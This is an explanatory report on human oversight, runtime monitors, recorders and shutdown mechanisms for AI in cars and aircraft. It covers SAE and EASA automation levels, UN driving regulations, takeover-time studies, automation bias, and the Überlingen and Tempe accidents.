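# Human oversight, audit trails and shutdown mechanisms for AI in cars and aircraft

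## What the safeguards are and why AI needs them

Car and aircraft manufacturers are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into functions that lives depend on, such as steering on a motorway or guiding an aircraft to a runway. They must be able to show that they have prevented dangerous errors, or that something will catch or contain the errors that remain. They do this with what engineers call safeguards, including people who approve or supervise decisions, explanations of what the system is doing, documents that link the finished system to its requirements, recorders, stop functions and separate monitors. Most of these are older than AI; flight recorders and emergency stop buttons came decades earlier. AI makes them more important because of the way engineers build it.

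### A trailer taken for sky

In a hypothetical case, a car is travelling at 100 km/h while a neural network, a program trained on examples, interprets its camera images. A white lorry trailer stands across the road 120 metres ahead, against a bright sky, and the network classifies it as sky. The car covers about 28 metres each second and needs 48 metres to stop if it brakes hard on a dry road (at 8 metres per second squared). That leaves 72 metres, or about two and a half seconds, for someone or something to notice the error and apply the brakes.

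The driver has the first chance to intervene. This arrangement, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, is called human-on-the-loop. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the system cannot carry out a decision until a person approves it. In a cockpit example from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper of March 2024, the AI suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or amends it. Approval works there because nothing happens while the pilot thinks. It would not help on the motorway, partly because there is so little time, and partly because approval can only stop actions the system proposes, and a network that has mistaken the trailer for sky does not propose braking.

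A European Commission expert group included both terms in a checklist for trustworthy AI, but EASA chose not to use them in its Concept Paper. EASA asks any applicant who uses them to supply definitions, so two manufacturers may write "human-in-the-loop" and mean different things.

A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that can override the AI, has the next chance to detect the trailer. It might compare the distance measured by a radar with the car's stopping distance. If it reacts in a tenth of a second, the car travels only three metres in that time. But the monitor cannot help if the radar also misses the trailer.

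A shutdown mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means of ending an AI system's control. In a car, it may be a pedal or button that disconnects the system, or an automatic manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a halt. It prevents a crash if used early enough and reduces the damage if used late. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h that begins braking 40 metres from a trailer hits it at about 41 km/h.

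The recorder produces an audit trail, the records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system and the people around it did. It cannot affect this crash, but its records let an investigator establish whether the driver or the system was driving and whether anyone braked. The manufacturer can then correct the same fault in other cars. EASA similarly intends data recording to be used for continuous safety monitoring in service and to support investigations.

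Explanations can be useful before or after a crash. If a display shows an empty road where the driver can see a trailer, the driver might take the wheel, while a technical analysis of the network's output helps engineers a month later. Traceability, the documented links between requirements and the finished system, helps prevent crashes by letting reviewers find problems before the car is on the road, for example that the training images contained no trailers seen from the side.

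### When switching off is safe

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Safety engineers usually describe it by what the vehicle does, such as "the car does not brake for an obstacle" or "the car brakes hard on an empty road". A monitor that brakes on weak evidence of an obstacle reduces the first hazard but increases the second. Engineers estimate how bad the outcome of each hazard could be, and the worse it is, the rarer the failure must be.

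They also look for a safe state, a condition with acceptably low risk that the system can reach and hold after a failure. A fail-safe design enters that state when something breaks, usually by shutting down. The standard example is a factory robot with an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors while brakes hold the arm, which in most cases ends the danger.

An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by landing, and the nearest suitable place may be hours away. Any function that keeps it flying must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that it continues after a failure, perhaps in a reduced form, until the aircraft lands. Designers achieve this with duplicate computers, separate power supplies and simpler backup controls.

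Cars fall somewhere between the two. A stationary car is much safer in a lay-by than in the fast lane, so a car with nobody ready to drive must keep steering and braking long enough to stop somewhere safe.

Whether an AI can be switched off safely depends more on what it does and who can take over than on the type of vehicle. If a crew switches off, in mid-flight, an AI that suggests radio frequencies, they lose only convenience, because the pilots are flying the aircraft themselves. Switching off an AI that flies the aircraft alone would cause the accident the switch was meant to prevent. EASA's changes to the Commission's checklist reflect this. The checklist asked about a "stop button" to "safely abort" an operation, and EASA replaced "abort" with "override", explaining that a stop button is a design choice that may not suit every system.

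The "kill switch" that American politicians debated in 2026 concerns AI models run in data centres. The computing for these models is spread over many sites, so it cannot be switched off at a single point (The Indian Express, 2026). But a car or aircraft carries its computers on board, and the hard part is controlling the vehicle once the AI has stopped.

### Levels of automation on the road

Whether a person can take over depends on the role the designers have given them, and the car and aviation industries each have a scale for that role. The car industry's scale is set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International. At Levels 3 to 5, the equipment is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while active. The operational design domain (ODD)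 in the table is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which the system is designed to work.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system |
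| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | Drives within its ODD | Takes over on request |
| 4: High Driving Automation | Drives within its ODD and brings itself to a safe stop | Need not take over |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | Drives wherever a human driver could | Need not take over |

The important boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an older one-page summary, the human driver monitors the surroundings up to Level 2, and the system does from Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the useful rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

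At Level 2 the driver should be looking at the road and may see the trailer. At Level 3 the person in the seat, called the fallback user, may be looking elsewhere while waiting for a request to take over. If the network has classified the trailer as sky, the trailer will not trigger that request. The fallback user is therefore a very weak safeguard against failures the system does not detect, though still a safeguard against those it does.

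SAE's levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, regardless of what happens in practice. In SAE's own example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 3 on a motorway and at Level 2 ten minutes later in town. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role. The joint international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is marked "to be revised", so its wording may change.

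### Levels of AI in aviation

EASA based its scale on authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The sub-levels below come from the 2024 Concept Paper. Level 0 is a later addition, which EASA (2026) described to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September.

| EASA level | What the AI-based system does | Authority of the person |
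|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct interaction |
| 1A: Assistance, human augmentation | Supports the person in gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B: Assistance, support for decisions | Supports the person in choosing a course of action | Full |
| 2A: Human-AI teaming, cooperation | Acts automatically; the person directs its decisions | Full |
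| 2B: Human-AI teaming, collaboration | Takes some decisions and acts, under supervision | Partial |
| 3A: Advanced automation, safeguarded | Decides and acts; the person can override for safety | Limited, upon an alert |
| 3B: Advanced automation, non-supervised | Decides and acts | None |

At Level 2A, an AI may continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can abandon it and go around. EASA's example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot and discusses changes of plan in ordinary speech. For Level 3A, EASA describes an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Level 3A has the same weakness as SAE Level 3, since the operator has no reason to act if an error triggers no alert.

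The level numbers on the two scales do not correspond. SAE's level changes with the feature in use, whereas EASA assigns each system one fixed level, the highest its capabilities reach. When in doubt, EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level. EASA also classifies only AI-based systems, so a conventional autopilot that follows rules written by engineers has no AI level, however much of the flight it handles.

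EASA sets the rigour demanded of a component according to the harm its failure could cause. This is called the assurance level, and it is separate from the AI level, which does not show how dangerous a failure would be. In aircraft design, assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, to E.

The upper end of the AI scale is still provisional. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the Concept Paper, with guidance for Level 3 operations, in which the person is remote or absent. It accepted comments until 12 August.

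### Why line-by-line review fails

The usual way to gain confidence in aircraft software starts from requirements. An engineer writes down what the system must do, for instance warn the crew if the aircraft descends below a set height with its wheels up. Others break this into smaller software requirements, write code for each one and record the links. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests. Engineers must justify or remove code that serves no requirement.

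A neural network also runs on code, and a reviewer can trace every line of it. The exercise reveals almost nothing. In a typical layer the code computes

output = f(W × input + b)

where W and b are stored numbers, called parameters, and f is a simple fixed function. The program repeats this for layer after layer. Whether the network can tell a trailer from the sky depends on the values in W and b, and no engineer wrote those. In supervised learning, the most common method, a training program compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on a set of examples, measures the difference with a cost function, and adjusts the parameters to make the difference smaller. It does this many times. At the end there may be millions of parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that satisfy "detect a vehicle across the road".

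Neural networks are also hard to test. For conventional software, engineers check that their tests have exercised every part of the code. A single photograph exercises practically all the code of an image network, so full coverage proves very little. Testing every possible input is impossible, because even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each black or white, has 2^1024 possible forms, a number with 309 digits. Engineers must instead argue that the network generalises, meaning that it performs well on new inputs.

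The difficulty also affects the safety calculation. According to EASA, aviation practice attributes random failures only to hardware. It assigns no failure rate to software itself and relies on a disciplined development process to keep errors acceptably unlikely. A trained network does not fit this approach because its behaviour is statistical. It may misclassify one image in several thousand while every part works as its designers intended, just as nothing broke in the motorway example.

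The 2026 journal paper *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* argues that existing standards such as DO-178, the main one for airborne software, are insufficient for AI because the basis of development shifts from requirements to data. EASA's answer is "learning assurance", a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. These checks are meant to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises and stays robust.

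EASA concedes in its 2024 paper that it may not always be possible to open the "AI black box", and calls for measures beyond these checks to deal with the remaining risk. To limit the possible harm, it will at first accept no AI component built by supervised learning that contains items at assurance levels A or B. It has also ruled out learning during operation. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that training takes place offline and updates go through a controlled change process.

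The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Applied strictly, that test would probably exclude most large neural networks from such work. EASA's position allows some of them, but the confidence that once came from reading the code must now come partly from outside the network, through the monitor, the crew and the limits on use.

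### Who has to accept the evidence

A finished design can legally enter public use by one of three routes. Aircraft go through certification, in which an aviation authority examines the design and the evidence for it and issues a certificate before the aircraft enters service. The European Union and many countries outside it use type approval for cars. An authority approves one vehicle type against technical regulations, and the manufacturer then builds every car of that type to match. The United States uses self-certification for cars, in which the manufacturer itself declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator can test it afterwards and order a recall.

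Aviation and car regulators therefore discover the same gap in the evidence at different times. Before an aircraft enters service, a manufacturer that cannot trace its network's behaviour to requirements must agree with the authority on what will count instead. EASA has begun to do this case by case. According to its AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, the agency applies its AI concept papers in current certification projects through special conditions, extra requirements written for a design feature that the existing rules do not cover. An American car maker faces no equivalent examination before sale, so the regulator may first see the problem in a crash report.

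## How authority is divided between the person and the AI

A person who approves or supervises an AI system can prevent an accident only if they notice the problem and can change the outcome in time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat understanding when to act and having enough control to act as separate conditions. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

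Whether an arrangement meets both conditions depends on five design choices:

- which decisions go to a person
- what the person sees and hears
- how long they have
- what happens if they do not answer
- whose decision prevails in a conflict

All five choices are easy to make for the AI that suggests radio frequencies, since a pilot who does nothing stays on the old frequency. They become harder when the vehicle keeps moving towards danger while the person decides.

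### The supervising driver

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars with SAE Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree vehicle rules. Under the regulation's original text, the driver remains responsible throughout, but the driver and the system share decisions in several ways.

The system steers within the lane and adjusts speed without the driver's confirmation, so the driver is on the loop for these tasks. For a manoeuvre such as a lane change, the manufacturer can choose between three forms. In the first, the driver commands the manoeuvre. In the second, the system proposes it and stays in the lane unless the driver confirms, which is a true human-in-the-loop arrangement. Even after the driver confirms, the system must not start unless the target lane is clear and the reason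 for the manoeuvre still exists. In the third, the system starts the manoeuvre itself after giving the driver notice, where possible at least three seconds, so a driver who does nothing has in effect agreed.

The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. A driver counts as visually disengaged when looking away from the areas relevant to driving, which do not include the instrument panel. The regulation sets the latest moment for each warning. For a driver who looks away and does not look back, the limits add up as follows.

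| Time since looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Requested eyes on the road | 181 metres |
| 8 seconds | Intensified the request with sound or vibration | 289 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take unassisted control immediately | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 metres |

The limits on taking hands off the wheel are looser. The system must make its first request after no more than five seconds without hands on the wheel, or ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must make a stronger request within another ten seconds, and start the stopping response within ten more. A driver who ignores every request could travel for 25 to 30 seconds before the car begins to stop. Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip stages. They must also provide a way to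 lock out a persistently inattentive driver until the next engine start. The lockout must apply, at the latest, once the car has begun more than one such stop.

These warnings would come too late for the driver in the trailer example. At 100 km/h the car covers the 120 metres to the trailer in 4.3 seconds, so a driver who looked away at the start would hit it before the first request was due. Monitoring can, however, make it more likely that the driver is already watching when something goes wrong. UNECE acknowledges that the equipment detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is paying attention to the road, a problem that grows with long periods of supervision.

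When the driver and the assistance system conflict, the driver's input normally takes priority. The driver can override the system's steering by turning the wheel, and the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Braking harder than the system overrides its speed control, which then stays off until the driver takes a separate action to resume it. The driver can also switch the whole system off at any time. But the assistance system must not suppress the car's automatic emergency braking, which can act without anyone's approval.

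### The fallback user

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane on motorway-type roads. They are SAE Level 3 systems, so the person in the driving seat may stop watching the road. The regulation originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The person no longer approves or corrects individual driving decisions. Their main job is to take over when the system issues a takeover request, which Regulation 157 calls a transition demand. Gaube and colleagues would call this handover, as distinct from error detection, where the person has to notice the mistake unprompted. The regulation relies on handover and requires very little error detection.

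*Fallback user* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines a fallback user partly by the ability to intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". A manufacturer that lets fallback users watch films must therefore allow enough time for someone watching a film to take over. Regulation 157 helps by requiring the car's own screens to stop showing anything unrelated to driving as soon as the takeover request begins, but this requirement does not apply to phones or books.

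The system must also check that someone is available to respond. It checks that the person is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. If it does not find them, it warns the person, and if the person does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. Someone watching a film can still blink, so the check mainly detects people who are asleep or have left the seat.

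If nobody takes over, the system starts a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the takeover request began. It must keep driving during those ten seconds, and if a collision becomes imminent it must brake or steer without waiting for the person. The driver can override the system at any time, but the regulation allows the system to weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. A driver who has just looked up from a film may swerve into a lorry in the next lane, and the system may briefly have better information.

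In June 2026 the UN forum adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations of their kind. One half of the package, draft UN Regulation 185, is still in a six-month objection period that began with a notice on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

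*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, summarises the two types of ADS feature in the new rules. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, and ADSF-2 features work without one. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the fallback user is ready. If the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to the mitigated risk condition, the new rules' name for the minimal risk condition (MRC).

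In April, SAE proposed clarifying that an ADSF-2 vehicle may still have a licensed driver on board but must not depend on that person for safety (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Under SAE's text, both ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 features would aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the conditions they were designed for. A British proposal in the same series, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic. An ADSF-1 feature could respond by handing control to the fallback user. A manufacturer could also use remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle.

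The person may also lose the power to override the system. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, the draft gave disabling the manual controls while the ADS is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. The blog wrongly describes Regulation 157 as a rule for driver assistance, so its account of the details needs some caution. Still, disabling the controls is reasonable in a vehicle whose passengers have no driving role, since a child should not be able to turn the wheel at 100 km/h. It also weakens any case for blaming the occupant. The international motoring federation FIA argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

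### How long a takeover takes

The ten seconds in Regulation 157 can be compared with takeover times measured in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. It measures takeover time from the start of a request or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In all the studies, people began with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

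Average takeover times vary widely between experiments. In one, people braked for a prominent red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. In another, with a 60-second countdown, they took an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation between people of 9.3 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives a better idea of typical times. Its 87 takeover times ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with a mean of 2.96 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds.

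Much of this variation reflects how long people had to take over. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, people who had three seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those who had seven took 3.04. The people with a 60-second countdown could probably have moved sooner but saw no need to. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate a driver's ability to take over from their motivation to do it. They found that people took over faster when the situation was more urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

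Drivers were generally slower to take over if a secondary task involved looking at something or holding a device. A driver holding a phone, for example, has to put it down before gripping the wheel. Drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none at all, which makes sense if they are looking elsewhere. Age had no consistent effect. Results for secondary tasks differ in some individual experiments, and in a model that Gold and colleagues built from six simulator experiments, the task's physical and mental load had only minor effects.

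The mean takeover time is a poor basis for choosing a time limit. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in their summer school slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers could be much slower than the means in their analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median, which suggests that a few slow people pull the average up. If takeover times had that ratio, a mean of three seconds and a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times, about one person in 100 would need more than eight seconds, and three in 1,000 more than ten. This is only a rough illustration, and it leaves out people who never respond.

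Taking hold of the controls is only part of a takeover. The person has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose a response and move their hands and feet, and these steps may not finish in that order. For example, a driver can grip the wheel by reflex before looking in the mirrors. Researchers therefore sometimes record separately when the driver first looks at the road, touches the wheel, checks a mirror and intervenes. In *Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation ended to stabilise their steering. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

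More time does seem to help. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed eleven studies and linked longer time limits with slower but better takeovers. They judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and considered ten seconds adequate, but warned that the driver's state and the traffic also matter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang (2025) attributed the finding of slower but better takeovers to the 129-study analysis. But according to Martens and Zhang, that analysis examined only the time takeovers took, not their quality, so the evidence for better takeovers has to come from other studies.

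Nearly all of these experiments used driving simulators, often with around 20 participants. People in a simulator know that researchers are watching and may expect something to happen, so a commuter whose system has worked for months may react more slowly. The figures also do not apply directly to drivers under Regulation 171, who should already have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

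### Decisions a person cannot approve

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres each second, so it covers about 361 metres in a ten-second takeover period. If it had to wait for that period to end before braking for an obstacle, it would also need its stopping distance. The total is

distance needed = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is speed, t is the waiting time and a is the braking rate. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, this comes to 361 + 82 = 443 metres. Long-range car radars typically reach 250 to 300 metres, and a bend or a lorry ahead may hide the obstacle until it is much closer. Even if the driver took over in three seconds, close to the average in Eriksson and Stanton's review, the car would need 190 metres.

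Emergency braking and swerving around an obstacle leave no time for human approval. The system has to act first, and the person can at most correct it afterwards. A takeover request works only when the system can predict when it will reach its limit, for example where the motorway ends in two kilometres, or when it can keep driving safely until the driver responds.

Time is only half of the test, because the outcome must also be acceptable if the person never answers.

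| Decision | Time available | If nobody answers | Suitable for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for an obstacle 120 metres ahead at 100 km/h | About 2.5 seconds | Collision | No |
| Change lanes to overtake a slow lorry | As long as the driver likes | The car follows the lorry | Yes |
| Take an exit 2 km ahead at 130 km/h | 55 seconds | The car misses the exit | Yes |
| Hand over before the motorway ends in 2 km | 55 seconds | The car must stop itself | Only with an automatic stop |

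Designers can sometimes choose which row a decision falls into. A system that proposes a lane change a kilometre before a closed lane gives the driver time to consider it, but if it waits until the barriers are 100 metres away, the decision becomes an emergency.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Aviation usually allows more time, because many decisions concern events several minutes away. Suppose two airliners are flying towards each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles a minute. An AI system predicts the conflict six minutes ahead, when they are 90 nautical miles apart, and recommends that the controller turn one of them ten degrees to the right.

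The controller needs to see the two predicted paths, the point where they come too close, and any other aircraft the turn would affect. If checking the recommendation, radioing it to the crew and hearing them repeat it takes a minute, more than four minutes remain before the aircraft come within five nautical miles of each other, a common minimum for radar separation. That leaves the controller time to reject the advice and try something else.

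However, doing nothing is safe only for a while, because the aircraft keep converging if the controller is busy and does not answer. The designer can have the system repeat the recommendation more insistently, alert a colleague, or eventually send the instruction directly to the aircraft. On EASA's scale, the last option can move the system from Level 1B (support for decisions) to Level 2B (supervised decisions), which leaves the person with less authority.

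A comparable recommendation to a flight crew might be to divert to another airport because of a storm. The pilots need to see the fuel remaining on arrival, the weather and the length of the runway, and they normally have minutes to decide. If they do not respond, the aircraft continues on its present route, which may be acceptable until fuel runs short. The captain has the final say.

Pilots have far less time to respond to a warning of imminent collision. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When two aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate to issue an instruction to climb to one crew and to descend to the other, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. TCAS follows rules written by engineers and is not AI. Pilots should begin responding within about five seconds, so they follow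 the instruction without asking a controller to approve it.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

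The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing which TCAS advisory either crew had received. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The danger arose because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's plan could also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level.

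In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators named both the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. They also blamed the rules for using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The rules did not settle whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller, and the crew had 36 seconds to decide.

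In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions to the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, who followed the controller and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

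## How well people supervise automated systems

The pilots at Überlingen heard clear alarms and had to choose between two instructions. Someone who supervises an automated system often gets no alarm and has to spot the error unaided, perhaps after months without a fault. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, explains why people are poorly suited to this job.

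Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. Companies install automation because it does the job better than a person, yet they ask a person to check that it is working. If a computer weighs more factors and decides faster than a person can, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

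### Why attention fades

Bainbridge drew on vigilance research by Norman Mackworth, who asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her claim goes further than Mackworth's results, in which performance declined but did not collapse. She recommended leaving the watching to an automatic alarm, then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

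People also come to trust a system more during the same uneventful hours. In a study published in 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, drivers whose car steered as well as controlled its speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

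Falling attention can cancel out an improvement in the automation, because

uncaught errors = errors the system makes × share the person misses

A manufacturer cannot assume that drivers will catch the same share of a system's errors after every update. In an invented example, a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million kilometres and drivers miss 10% of them, so 10 go uncaught. An improved version makes only 20, but drivers have come to trust it and miss 60%, so 12 go uncaught. A large enough improvement would outweigh any loss of attention.

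### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on a system's advice so heavily that one follows wrong advice, or does nothing because the system gave none. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

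In an experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, twenty-four people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic routine monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. In a second experiment, people who had nothing else to do detected failures well. People therefore miss failures partly because they are bored and partly because they move their attention to whatever seems to need it more.

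The type of error also affects how well people supervise automation. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct advice in a process-control simulation. The advice disappeared for some participants and was wrong for others. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. A network that mistakes a trailer for sky produces the more harmful kind of failure, because the display shows a clear road.

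The same thing happens to professionals who approve an AI's suggestions one at a time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced group. Unlike drivers, these radiologists could also take their time.

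### Lost skill

A person who notices an error still has to take over, usually when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge pointed out that this takes more skill than normal operation, and that the skill fades without use. An operator who has only been watching also needs time to work out what the process is doing. She reported that plant operators who controlled processes by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills people had learned from manual control, and that later generations would never acquire them.

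Evidence from pilots is mixed. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising an instrument failure.

The clearest recent evidence about AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing those done before the centres introduced an AI detection aid with those done after. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

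EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and they expressed a similar concern that people would lose knowledge and ability if AI even partially took over tasks. These are opinions about the future, so they are weaker evidence than the simulator tests.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, at about 70 km/h. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

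The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
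| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | The software places an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
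| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's input disengages the system | Turns the wheel |

The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings, although its operators met them regularly and trained for them.

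Uber programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert that the delay had begun. Afterwards the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7, but it had only 1.2 seconds left when it predicted the collision.

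The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, obtained similar results on a test track.

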